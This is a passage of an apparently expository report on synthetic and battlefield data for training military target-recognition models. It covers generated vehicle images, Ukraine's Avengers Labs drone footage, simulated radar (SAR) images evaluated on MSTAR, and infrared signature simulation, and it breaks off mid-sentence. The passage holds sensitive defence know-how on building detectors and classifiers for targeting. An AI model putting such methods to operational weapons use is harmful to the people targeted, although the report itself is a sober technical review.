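*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, summarises two non-military studies with less favourable results. Hennicke and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion and got worse results than with comparable real images, even after they modified the method. Geng and colleagues searched the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion for real pictures of what they wanted to classify. Training on those pictures consistently gave better results than training on generated ones.

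These results are consistent with TNO's. In TNO's experiment, generated images were also worse than the photographs they were based on, and the gap grew with the number of photographs. The generated images helped only when added to the photographs. The same was true in a civilian study the TNO reviewers cite, in which Azizi and colleagues improved a classifier by adding many generated images to a large collection of real ones.

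Geng's comparison suggests that military users should look for more photographs before generating images. In TNO's case, going from eight photographs per class to 24 raised the score by 0.20, far more than adding generated images did. But for a new Russian vehicle with eight known photographs, there may be no others to find. A generator is most useful in that situation, although it also has the least to learn from. Meier recommends adding synthetic images to training sets only with great caution and under the supervision of machine learning experts.

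### Vehicles with the wrong number of axles

Renderers and generative models can both leave out parts of a vehicle, such as a hatch, but only generative models can also add parts, such as an extra wheel. Meier lists launchers out of proportion to their trucks and wrong numbers of axles as typical errors in generated images of military vehicles. He is writing about deception, where such errors would reveal that an image is fake, but they also matter in training.

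TNO's procedure can mislabel images because it takes each label from the generator that made the image. A Boxer has four axles and a Fuchs has three, but if the Boxer generator produces a vehicle with three axles, it is still labelled a Boxer. The detector then learns that the number of axles is a poor guide to the type, although it is one of the easiest ways to tell the two apart. Grounding DINO can't catch the mistake because it is only prompted to find a "military vehicle".

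The researchers checked for such errors mostly indirectly. They looked at samples and tested the finished detector on real photographs, which is the stronger check. The detector already located vehicles well, and the extra training images mainly helped it tell vehicle types apart, so the generated vehicles must have had enough correct detail to be useful on average. But a gain averaged over fifteen classes could hide one vehicle that FLUX draws badly. Fokkinga and colleagues give no count of faulty vehicles, but someone who teaches vehicle recognition to soldiers could probably count them in a few days by going through the 2,250 images.

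ControlNet reduces the problem, as Meier also notes, because the outline fixes the wheels and the gun in place. But TNO took edges only from the vehicle, so the vehicle can look sharper than the background, which could encourage shortcut learning. The researchers don't think this mattered for large, close vehicles, but they warn that it could for small or distant ones.

### Footage from Ukraine

Ukraine has more real footage than anyone can watch, while most NATO countries have too little. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that over 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air and mentions recordings from acoustic sensors and electronic warfare systems as well as video. Reuters reported on 12 March, in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), that Ukraine would let its allies train drone software on its battlefield data.

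The government runs the scheme through a platform called Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform holds five million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, the army's battle management system. They show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aircraft such as Shahed attack drones. The sensors used include daylight and infrared cameras, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* describes videos of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid a drone, reactions that no laboratory could stage safely.

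Five million frames is over 10,000 times as many as TNO's 360 training photographs, but this ratio overstates the difference in variety because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. At 25 frames a second, five million frames would make about 56 hours of continuous video. The number of separate scenes matters more than the number of frames. The defence minister said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI*, so the set should still be very varied.

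The ministry also says that a system trained on these data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night, and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't explain how it counted "all" targets. Presumably annotators marked the ones they could see, so a hidden howitzer that both they and the software missed would not lower the figure.

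### Who may use it

Companies can apply if they have no Russian owners, managers or businesses, are not under sanctions and do not operate in occupied territory. Partner countries can also join, and Britain was the first, under a partnership signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) is not legally binding and leaves each country in control of its own data.

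A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and that the companies work inside a secure environment and can't download the dataset. By then more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, according to the ministry's announcement in *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

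The British government seems to want the data for more than improving drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that the government was considering using the data for decision support and for identifying targets.

Because of the restrictions, researchers without access to Avengers Labs have little means of checking or interpreting a score achieved there, whereas anyone can repeat TNO's experiment with photographs of tanks collected from the internet.

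Enabled Intelligence, an American company that labels imagery for the US government, also sells what it says is more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from the war to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive would not say where the footage came from, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026). Half a million hours is 57 years of video, and people can't have checked every frame, so a buyer should ask how much of it was labelled by software and how often the software was wrong.

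Academics have published smaller datasets under quite different terms. Access to *Z-FPV-v1*, a collection of footage of attack drones waiting in ambush on the ground, requires manual approval for each user, and its terms forbid any use in targeting systems.

### Combining the footage with synthetic data

The British-Ukrainian declaration names synthetic data as a subject for joint academic research but gives no details. The French company AI Verse, which sells rendered images, and the Swedish company Scaleout have a more specific plan. In June 2026 they announced that they would combine their products, as Defence Blog reported in *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. AI Verse's images would train a first version of a detector before any footage exists. Scaleout would then improve it through federated learning, in which each site trains a copy on its own footage, which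 stays there, and sends only the changes to the detector's internal numbers to a central program. The program combines these changes into a new version for all sites.

The West Point tank experiment, whose real images were mostly drone pictures from the war, is the closest thing to a published test of this combination. In that experiment, training in the same order worked nearly as well as mixing real and synthetic images. AI Verse says that organisations operating in Ukraine use or test its images, but Defence Blog points out that nobody has independently verified any improvement. With federated learning, someone at each site still has to label the drones in the new footage, or the detector will be trained on its own predictions.

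Avengers Labs could be just as valuable for testing. A company can render as many training images as it likes, but it has few real battlefield images to test a detector on. If it held some of the Ukrainian frames back from training, it could use them to measure how well one trained mostly on synthetic images performs on scenes with smoke, mud and improvised armour.

### What the footage cannot supply

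Drone footage from the war in Ukraine shows plenty of fields, tree lines and ruined towns, but no Arctic tundra and no desert like those where NATO armies have fought. Enabled Intelligence's chief executive was therefore wrong to tell DefenseScoop that it contains "every weather condition, every terrain type". A Norwegian brigade would still need photographs or rendered images of vehicles in deep snow among birches.

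Most of the frames were filmed from above by small drones. A detector trained on them may do badly on images from a reconnaissance vehicle, whose camera is close to the ground and often captures only a turret above a hedge. Video is no use for training a sonar classifier, and the ministry does not list the acoustic and electronic recordings that Ukraine collects among the data for Avengers Labs.

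The targets in the dataset are mostly Russian equipment in its present state. Ukraine keeps adding new frames, so the dataset should follow changes such as a new type of turret cage, but only after someone has filmed enough examples and the release delay has passed. A designer with a sketch of the cage could add it to a 3D model in an afternoon. The war provides no footage of equipment that has not yet reached the front or of adversaries other than Russia. NATO armies also have to recognise their own vehicles, including types that Ukraine does not have. The ministry lists broad categories such as "tanks" but doesn't say whether the labels distinguish a T-90 from a Leopard.

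Drone footage also leaves out some situations. Drones fly where their operators expect to find something, and rarely in thick fog or storms. Heavy jamming can cut the video just when the situation becomes unusual. The best-camouflaged vehicles are also missing from the labels, because the annotators overlooked them, as the drone operators had. If such a vehicle appears in a frame, it counts as background, and the detector learns to ignore it. In a rendered scene, the rendering program has the position of every vehicle, so it can label even well-hidden ones.

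## Recognising vehicles in radar images after training on simulated radar

Radar works in thick fog and through cloud, where a camera records little or nothing. It also works by day and by night because it sends out its own radio waves, which metal vehicles reflect strongly. But radar images of military vehicles are even harder to get than photographs, because press officers and hobbyists don't take them. Most published research on simulated radar therefore relies on one collection of American recordings from the 1990s.

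### How a moving antenna makes an image

A radar beam spreads as it travels, so a small antenna gives a blurred picture. The width of the blur is roughly

blur ≈ wavelength × distance / antenna width

A radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres and an antenna one metre wide cannot distinguish two objects 10 kilometres away if they are less than about 300 metres apart. The antenna would have to be hundreds of metres long to show the parts of a tank at that distance.

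Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) gets the same effect by moving a small antenna. An aircraft flies in a straight line, sending out pulses and recording their echoes. A computer combines the echoes as if one antenna as long as the flight path had received them. In this example, about 500 metres of flight would let the radar separate objects 30 centimetres apart along the flight path. The radar separates objects at different distances from the aircraft by how long their echoes take to return.

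"Synthetic" in SAR refers to this artificial long antenna, not to synthetic data. A SAR image that a real aircraft takes of a real tank is measured data.

In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright dots next to a dark shadow, against a grainy background of ground echoes called clutter. The brightest dots come from right-angled corners, because these reflect the wave straight back to the radar. If the tank turns by a few degrees, some dots vanish and others appear. A recogniser therefore needs training images from many headings (azimuths) and several depression angles (the angles at which the radar points down).

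### Computing a radar image from a 3D model

An exact calculation of the radio waves around a tank takes too long to repeat thousands of times, so simulators use approximations. They treat the waves as rays that bounce off surfaces like light off a mirror, then calculate how much of each ray the last surface sends back.

*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes two French simulators that calculate radar echoes from a 3D model in different ways. The engineering company Scalian has developed MOCEM for the French procurement agency DGA for more than twenty years. MOCEM searches the model for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each echo from a formula. Scalian's newer simulator, Salsa, fires a dense grid of rays at the model, follows each ray through several bounces and adds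 up what returns.

Both programs place the echoes on a grid, which gives an ideal image of sharp points without noise. A last step blurs each point and adds noise from the receiver's electronics to imitate the radar. To save time, both usually compute the echoes only from the middle of the flight path. This leaves out some effects, such as the gradual change in a shadow as the aircraft passes.

Errors enter at every stage, and Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) list many from their own work in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*. They compared 3D models from the internet with photographs of the vehicles that the American radar had recorded. Their model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked the front winch. Fittings at the rear of the BTR-60 personnel carrier were too high, which created a corner reflection that the measured images don't contain. The ZSU-23-4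 anti-aircraft gun carried a wooden log that the simulator treated as metal. Several movable parts were also in the wrong position, including the blade of a bulldozer and the turret of a T-72 tank, and at a wavelength of 3 centimetres even an open hatch changes the image.

The team couldn't know the ground around the vehicles and didn't try to copy it. It could accurately simulate only the radar, because an air force usually knows its own sensor's resolution and noise.

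### Matched pairs of measured and simulated images

The American recordings are known as MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released them in the late 1990s. Researchers normally use ten vehicles: two tanks, four other armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. They train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Each image shows one vehicle, and accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. Random guessing would give 10 per cent, and modern networks trained on the measured images reach about 99 per cent.

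A network trained on simulated images may do much worse on measured ones because the simulator's physics is poor, or because the 3D model differs from the vehicle that was measured, for instance in where its turret points. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a dataset that American researchers built to separate these causes. It pairs each measured image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle. The researchers started with detailed 3D models from the MSTAR programme and corrected their errors. They then adjusted doors, hatches and equipment until the models matched photographs and notes from the recording campaign. They also used the real radar's settings in the simulation.

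The remaining differences within a pair come mostly from the simulation. The makers list flat ground without stones or plants, approximate physics, and vehicle surfaces without dents or dirt. These differences made accuracy drop sharply when the makers trained a network on the simulated half and tested it on the measured half.

The public version is small, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. It covers ten vehicle types, five of which are also among MSTAR's usual ten, and includes only headings between 10 and 80 degrees.

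### Ten ways of training, and a harder test

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how the network learns. They trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested on its measured ones. Some of their techniques make training harder, for example by adding random noise to the images or switching off random parts of the network (dropout). Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right answer. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and a cosine loss changes how the training program scores errors. Adversarial training slightly alters each image in the way that most increases the network's error.

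The first column of figures below gives their results with ResNet18, a fairly small standard network. Averaging several networks raised their best results to almost 95 per cent.

| Training technique | SAMPLE as published | Harder test | Harder test, random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 39% |
| Label smoothing | 77% | 40% | 42% |
| Mixup | 80% | 39% | 48% |
| Cosine loss | 76% | 38% | 40% |
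| Adversarial training | 77% | 40% | 48% |
| Noise and dropout | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise, dropout, mixup | 90% | 49% | 48% |
| Noise, dropout, cosine loss | 89% | 46% | 54% |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 90% | 47% | 66% |

The other two columns come from a 2022 French study by Camus and colleagues, who suspected that SAMPLE was too easy. Its makers had shifted each measured image to line the vehicle up with the one in the matching simulated image. Nobody could do this in the field, because finding the matching image requires knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues undid the shifts and added measured images of other T-72s and BMP-2s, with different equipment from the 3D models. The best score fell from 91 to 49 per cent, then rose to 66 per cent when they randomly shifted the vehicles in the training images.

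They made both changes to the test at once, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The partial recovery suggests that alignment accounted for much of the drop, at least for networks with adversarial training. Even this harder test was favourable, since three quarters of the simulated images still matched the recorded vehicles exactly.

Pairing is a good way to find faults in a simulator, but it removes the part of the sim-to-real gap that comes from not knowing the target. Scores on matched pairs are therefore higher than scores in the field would be. They can also favour the wrong method. Adversarial training by itself was one of the weaker techniques on SAMPLE, but it was the best when the French team trained networks on MOCEM images of its inaccurate models and tested them on MSTAR. It scored only 27 per cent, or 54 per cent with random shifts, while label smoothing with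 noise and dropout, the best technique on SAMPLE, scored 20 per cent.

All of these networks trained without any sign of trouble, so without measured test images the researchers would not have known that their classifiers failed most of the time.

### The French recipe

For their own method, Camus and colleagues simulated each of the ten MSTAR vehicles at every half degree of heading and at three depression angles, producing 21,600 images. The simulation took two weeks on two ordinary computers. They then used domain randomisation, in which a program gave each image a new resolution, level of receiver noise, strength and texture of ground clutter, and vehicle position before every pass through the data. The program also erased half of the vehicle's brightest dots at random so that the network could not depend on any particular one.

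To this they added adversarial training. If g is the direction in which a change to the image's pixels increases the network's error fastest, the program trains on

altered image = image + ε × g / |g|

where |g| is the length of g and ε (here 2) limits the size of the change. A network that has to cope with the most harmful small changes probably depends less on fine details, which are also what a simulator is most likely to get wrong.

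The team measured what each step contributed to accuracy on the measured MSTAR test images.

| Training on MOCEM images only | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 19% or 24% |
| + random shifts | 26% or 43% |
| + randomised radar, clutter and bright dots | 50% |
| + adversarial training | 67% |
| + a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73% |
| + averaging ten networks | 74% |
| + averaging over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75% |

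The first two rows have two figures because, without randomisation, an engineer has to choose one level of ground clutter. The higher figure is for a level close to that of the real MSTAR field, and the lower one is for a level about a third as strong. With random shifts, choosing the weaker level lowered the result by 17 points. Full randomisation gave a result 7 points above the higher figure and required no knowledge of the field.

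The result varied greatly between vehicles, from 96 per cent for the 2S1 howitzer to 48 per cent for the BRDM-2 scout car.

In a smaller comparison with five vehicles, increasing the number of simulated training images from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy, from 64 to 79 per cent. TNO had seen no benefit from doubling its rendered photographs of vehicles, but the extra radar images covered headings between those in the smaller set, where the pattern of dots is different.

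A score of 75 per cent is well below the 95 per cent that a well-known earlier network reached after training on measured images, but that network was trained and tested on the same vehicles. When Camus and colleagues retrained it with only one T-72 and one BMP-2 and tested it on others of the same type, its accuracy fell from 93 to 72 per cent for the T-72 and from 80 to 68 per cent for the BMP-2. Their own classifier, trained without any measured images, reached 77 and 80 per cent. The comparison covers only two types of vehicle and is somewhat unfair, because it sets ten large networks with every available aid against a single older one. It does show that a network trained on measured images can also lose accuracy when it is tested on a T-72 with different equipment.

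### Simulated vehicles in measured scenes

A classifier can identify a vehicle only after the vehicle has been located. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (Camus, Louvigné and colleagues, 2024), Scalian and the DGA trained detectors to find vehicles in larger scenes without identifying their type. They had no large measured images containing vehicles, so they inserted vehicles simulated with MOCEM into MSTAR's vehicle-free images of countryside and buildings.

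A vehicle blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow, so the shadow has to be added to the background image along with the vehicle's echoes. MOCEM supplies the echoes and a mask of the shadow. The program cuts the shadow's shape out of the background, fills it with receiver noise and blurs it as the radar would. It then adds the echoes and compresses the range of brightness. The researchers placed one to three vehicles at random in each training scene, including on top of buildings, because they thought implausible positions would make the detectors more robust.

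A detector could learn to spot traces of the insertion instead of the vehicle, so the team built four sets of test images. For one set, a second network, also trained on simulated images, cut measured vehicles and their shadows out of the MSTAR recordings for the program to insert elsewhere. Another set joined whole MSTAR images together, so every vehicle stayed on its original ground. The team scored two standard detectors by average precision with an overlap threshold of 0.25.

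| Test images | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles inserted in measured scenes | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Measured vehicles inserted in measured scenes | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Patchwork of measured images | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Simulated house and tree, scored as if they were targets | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The patchwork is the strongest evidence that the detectors recognise vehicles and not traces of insertion, because it contains no inserted objects and they still found the vehicles. It is also an easier test, with no trees or buildings to confuse them. A detector that looked for traces of insertion would have reported the inserted house and tree as vehicles, which these detectors rarely did. However, a house is not much like a tank, and the team didn't insert a tractor or a civilian lorry, which would have been a harder test.

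The detectors did slightly better on inserted measured vehicles than on simulated ones, so the sim-to-real gap was negative. The program that made both the training scenes and the simulated test scenes may have made the simulated test vehicles harder to find by erasing some of their bright dots, so the negative gap doesn't mean that the simulation was perfect.

The low overlap threshold also makes the results look better. At the usual 0.5, Faster R-CNN scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on the three sets with vehicles. The researchers argue that a vehicle covers so few pixels that a box can look right and still fail at 0.5. Their argument is reasonable if an analyst will check the location anyway, but less so if a weapon has to aim at it.

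### Better physics and more varied ground

In 2025, Camus and colleagues compared two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, using the same 3D models, materials and training method for both. The classifier reached 80.6 per cent accuracy on the measured MSTAR images after training on MOCEM images, and 86.4 per cent after training on Salsa images. The gap of almost six points is large for simulators that share most of their assumptions and differ mainly in how they find and calculate reflections.

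Training on both together gave 87.9 per cent. The researchers think the errors of one simulator partly offset the other's. The combined set was presumably also twice as large, which could account for some of the 1.5-point gain. The classifier still mistook a fifth of the T-72s for the similar T-62.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) examined one possible weak point in the simulated physics, the radar waves that bounce between vehicle and ground. Camus, Monteux and colleagues simulated the same 21,600 views with different ground surfaces and trained classifiers on each set.

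| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Gently undulating | 82.3% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.4% |
| All nine rough surfaces mixed | 86.5% |

Leaving out these reflections lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points, and choosing an unsuitable rough surface lowered it by up to four. Training on a mix of all nine surfaces was as accurate as training on the best single surface, which an engineer could have identified only with measured images. Averaging five networks trained on the mix raised accuracy to 87 per cent.

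As far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so they couldn't use the measured images to test whether the mixture also helps on other kinds of ground. They used simulated images instead. On ground unlike that in their training images, classifiers trained on a single surface scored about four points lower than those trained on the mixture. Salsa made both the training and the test images, so this result is only weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on real wet clay or gravel.

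By contrast, increasing the density from one ray per square centimetre to one per square millimetre did not make the classifier more accurate, but it increased Salsa's running time for the whole set from seven minutes to seven hours. Accuracy fell to 42 per cent only when each ray represented a patch about 30 centimetres wide. For this task, fidelity depended on including reflections from rough ground, which a finer grid of rays could not replace.

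Since 2022, the team has tested every version of its classifier on the same 3,203 images. Reusing a test set makes it easier to settle, even unintentionally, on choices that suit those images. However, Camus and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had obtained similar results with different vehicles and another radar, in a trial where the people who trained the classifier never saw the test data. This trial would be better evidence than a higher score on MSTAR, but they published no figures for it.

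### Generative models and the NATO task groups

Two NATO research task groups reported on machine learning for radar in 2025. SET-283 tried generative adversarial networks and latent diffusion (diffusion on compressed images). SET-288 shared SAMPLE and simulated clutter data among participating nations. SET-288 probably grew out of a 2019 plan for an exploratory team, NATO's *Integrating Compressive Sensing and Machine Learning Techniques for Radar Applications*. The plan also invited Australia, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland.

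Camus and colleagues point out that research teams usually have their own simulators, 3D models, materials and test images, so their scores can't be compared. Sharing data solves this problem, but nations that all work on SAMPLE will also share its weaknesses. The French results suggest that they could agree on a method that fails with less accurate 3D models.

Generative models have a different weakness, which is that they need existing images to learn from. Two teams, one American and one French, had earlier used adversarial networks to make simulated radar images look more like measured ones, and classifiers trained on the results reached almost 95 per cent accuracy. The networks had to learn from measured images, however, and the French team found that the networks could not improve images of a vehicle type missing from the training data, as a new adversary vehicle would be. Adversarial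 networks are also hard to train. *SAR Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) lists instability and low diversity among their problems, including mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing nearly the same image. Diffusion models are an attempt to avoid these problems, but they too learn from existing images.

Physics simulation therefore remains the main option for a vehicle without radar recordings. *Physics-Based GPU-Accelerated SAR Simulator for ATR Database Generation*, a paper for the NATO meeting SET-273, presents KAISAR, a ray-tracing program from the company MetaSensing. One of the program's purposes is to produce labelled training images, and the paper's examples show two ships from 72 directions.

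### How much of the score comes from the vehicle

The MSTAR images of a vehicle type often all have the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). Researchers have known about this flaw since 2004. A network can therefore learn to identify a T-72 by the patch of field where it stood. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains that the standard test doesn't expose this because the same patches appear in the test images.

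In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured the effect with a modern network. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases.

This proves that the background is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network uses the background when the vehicle is also visible. The vehicle alone is also enough, since Heiligers and Huizing, whom Shaya cites, reached 97.2 per cent accuracy after removing everything else from the images. Belloni and colleagues found that removing the clutter cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on complete images from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. The drop suggests that the classifier relied on the clutter, although some of it may have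 come from the unfamiliar look of the edited images.

The French classifiers trained only on simulated images can't have used this shortcut, because the clutter in each image was random and the ground therefore contained no information about the vehicle. Their 87 per cent on MSTAR has to come from the vehicle and its shadow, whereas networks trained on measured images may have reached 99 per cent partly by recognising the field. The difference between the two figures therefore probably overstates how much worse simulated training data are.

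ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset, has about 97,000 measured images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. When the training and test images came from the same places, Shaya's network scored 90.8 per cent, and it still scored 63.3 per cent with the vehicle blanked out. When he trained it on two simple kinds of terrain and tested it on three cluttered ones, the score fell to 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new scenes. It relied on the background even more than Shaya's network, which had been pretrained on ordinary photographs.

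The French studies did not test their classifiers on measured images with such a change of scene, or with a large change in viewing angle. The classifiers were trained at depression angles of 16 to 18 degrees and tested at 15. In ATRNet-STAR, accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent when that angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Using more training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A simulator could supply any missing angle cheaply, and this may be one of its best uses, although Shaya worked only with measured images.

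He also found that having training images of only some vehicle types from the test angle can be worse than having none. At a distance of 45 degrees, the network recognised 22.4 per cent of vehicles when it had no training images from the test angle. When it had them for most types but not for a few, its accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because it mostly assigned them to the types it had seen from that angle. An army that has measured images of its own vehicles but only simulated images of the enemy's could face a similar problem. The classifier might learn that anything with the texture of a real radar image is friendly. Adding simulated images of the army's own vehicles would at least make that shortcut less reliable.

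## Simulated infrared images of ships and vehicles

An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. It works in darkness and, unlike a radar, sends out no signal that an opponent could detect. Armies use infrared cameras to find vehicles, and some anti-ship missiles use them to find ships. Navies treat infrared images of their own ships as sensitive, so developers have few to train models on.

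Graphics software can give a tank the same green paint at any hour, but the tank's temperature changes with its engine, the sun and the weather over the previous several hours.

### From heat to image

An infrared simulator divides the surface of the 3D model into small plates and keeps a heat account for each one:

change in stored heat = absorbed sunlight + absorbed infrared from sky and ground + heat from the engine and neighbouring plates − emitted infrared − heat lost to the air

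The user has to supply the engine's heat. The loss to the air depends on the wind. Packard, Datema and colleagues (2025), in *Improving MuSES EO/IR target and background scene simulation accuracy*, calculate it with MuSES, a commercial simulator that US defence agencies use, from a simple rule:

heat lost per square metre = h × (surface temperature − air temperature)

h = 5.7 + 3.8 × wind speed in metres per second

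In a wind of 2.8 metres per second, the convective heat transfer coefficient h is about 16. Behind a wall, where the air may move at a tenth of that speed, h is about 7, so a warm plate there loses heat to the air less than half as fast.

Once the simulator has the temperatures, it calculates how much infrared each plate emits. Over all wavelengths, this is

emitted power per square metre = ε × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

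where T is the temperature in kelvin and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface emits. Most paints are close to 1, while glass is somewhat lower and polished metal much lower. An opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so a window on a ship's bridge may look cold because it reflects the sky. A camera covers only part of the spectrum, usually the mid-wave band (wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres) or the long-wave band (about 8 to 14), so the simulator repeats the calculation for the camera's own band.

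The air between the target and the camera absorbs some of this infrared and adds some of its own:

infrared at the camera = t × (emitted + reflected infrared) + infrared from the air

Here t is the share that gets through. If t is 0.5, the contrast between a tank and the field just behind it halves. Water vapour absorbs infrared strongly at many wavelengths, so t depends on humidity as well as distance. The last step adds the camera's blur, noise and limited resolution, as in a radar simulator.

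### The same vehicle at dawn and at noon

A steel plate 5 millimetres thick that absorbs 600 watts of sunlight per square metre at first warms by almost two degrees a minute, while armour 10 centimetres thick warms by less than a tenth of a degree. A parked tank therefore looks different in infrared at different times of day.

After a clear night, a tank's thin mudguards have radiated their heat to the sky and may be colder than the air, while the thick hull still holds some warmth from the day before. At noon, the mudguards in the sun are hot and the hull is still warming. In between, the tank and the ground often reach about the same temperature, and the tank almost disappears from the image. If the crew has just driven ten kilometres, the engine deck, exhaust and tracks are bright at any hour.

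A detector trained only on noon images may do badly at dawn, even if the 3D model was good. To simulate dawn properly, an engineer also needs to know the previous night's weather, including whether it was cloudy.

Abstracts published by SPIE, the international optics society, describe a German alternative to calculating everything from first principles. The Fraunhofer thermal object model predicts an object's temperature from the air temperature, wind speed, humidity, sunlight and thermal radiation from the sky and ground. A program adjusts seven properties of the object until the predictions match temperatures measured 288 times a day for at least a day. This also works for meadows, forests and sand, whose thermal properties would be hard to look up. However, the object has to be measured first, so the method can't be used for objects that are unavailable for measurement, such as an adversary's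 new tank. The developers demonstrated the model on an unclassified decoy of a vehicle.

### Field trials with simple metal objects

If a simulated tank is three degrees too cold, the error could come from the wind, the paint, the engine or the 3D model. To test the physics separately, researchers use a CUBI, a metal object with flat square faces whose shape and materials they know exactly. Van Iersel, van Eijk and colleagues (2015), in *Infrared signature evolution of a CUBI*, left one outdoors and tracked the temperature of each face to find which weather conditions affected it most. Lewis, Merken and Vandewal (2018), in *Evolution of the statistical fluctuations in the measured temperature differences*, mounted another on a roof at the Belgian Royal Military Academy. They treat the sun as the main source of heat, so a face's temperature depends heavily on the direction it points.

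The NATO task group MSG-181, whose report came out in 2025, used CUBIs in a two-week field trial in a humid subtropical climate and ran a matching virtual trial. The field trial was probably the one in coastal Florida that Eisele, Seiffer and colleagues (2023) describe in *An electrooptical propagation and signature experiment in a humid environment*. Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, ran the Florida trial with partners for two NATO research groups. One group was studying physics-based scene simulators for decision support, and the other was studying tactical decision aids, programs that use weather data to predict how well a sensor will work. Both needed measurements to show how much each environmental factor affects the predictions. Humid coastal air is a demanding test because errors in t grow with distance.

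Packard and colleagues report simulation errors in degrees for a simpler trial. In August 2017, a team in Michigan placed two barrels, one empty and one full of water, behind concrete walls that blocked the prevailing wind. For 15 hours, sensors recorded the weather and the temperatures of five surfaces on each barrel. The researchers simulated the day twice with MuSES. The first run used the same wind speed everywhere, and the second used RapidFlow, an add-on that estimates the airflow around each object.

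With uniform wind, the simulated top of the empty barrel was up to 7 °C too cold, because the simulator cooled it with wind that the walls had blocked. With local airflow, the error stayed around 1 °C after the first few hours. Over all surfaces, the median error fell from 3.1 to 0.5 °C for the empty barrel and from 1.3 to 0.1 °C for the full one. The error grew only on the south-facing sides, mainly in the midday sun, and the researchers don't yet know why.

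Packard and colleagues work with ThermoAnalytics, which sells both programs, and a scene with barrels behind a wall suits an add-on that models shelter from the wind. Still, with the same 3D model and materials in both simulations, a single weather input caused an error of 7 °C, which is large for a camera that can detect differences of a fraction of a degree.

The researchers also simulated a Chinese Type 054A frigate with its engines off. In long-wave infrared, the windward and sheltered sides looked similar when the simulation used uniform wind, but clearly different when it used local airflow. The researchers had no measurements of a real frigate to check which result was more accurate. SPIE's *Use of remote sensing to validate electro-optic prediction models* warns that many such tools are "marketed as tested products, but lack sufficient validation". It describes FESTER, an experiment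 that tested prediction models in real conditions for more than a year, whereas the two weeks in Florida covered only one season in one climate.

### Ten simulated ships and one real video

In *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, Volonakis et al., 2020), a British team from Cranfield University, the missile manufacturer MBDA and Oxford tried to train a ship detector without any real infrared images. They built 3D models of ten ships: three corvettes, three frigates (including the Type 054A), three destroyers and a ferry.

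They did not calculate the ships' temperatures from the weather. A program drew a random temperature for each surface and made the funnels about 40 °C hotter, and it did this nine times for each ship. CounterSim, a program that simulates missiles approaching their targets, then produced long-wave images from every degree of heading, at three camera angles and ten distances between 1 and 10 kilometres. This gave

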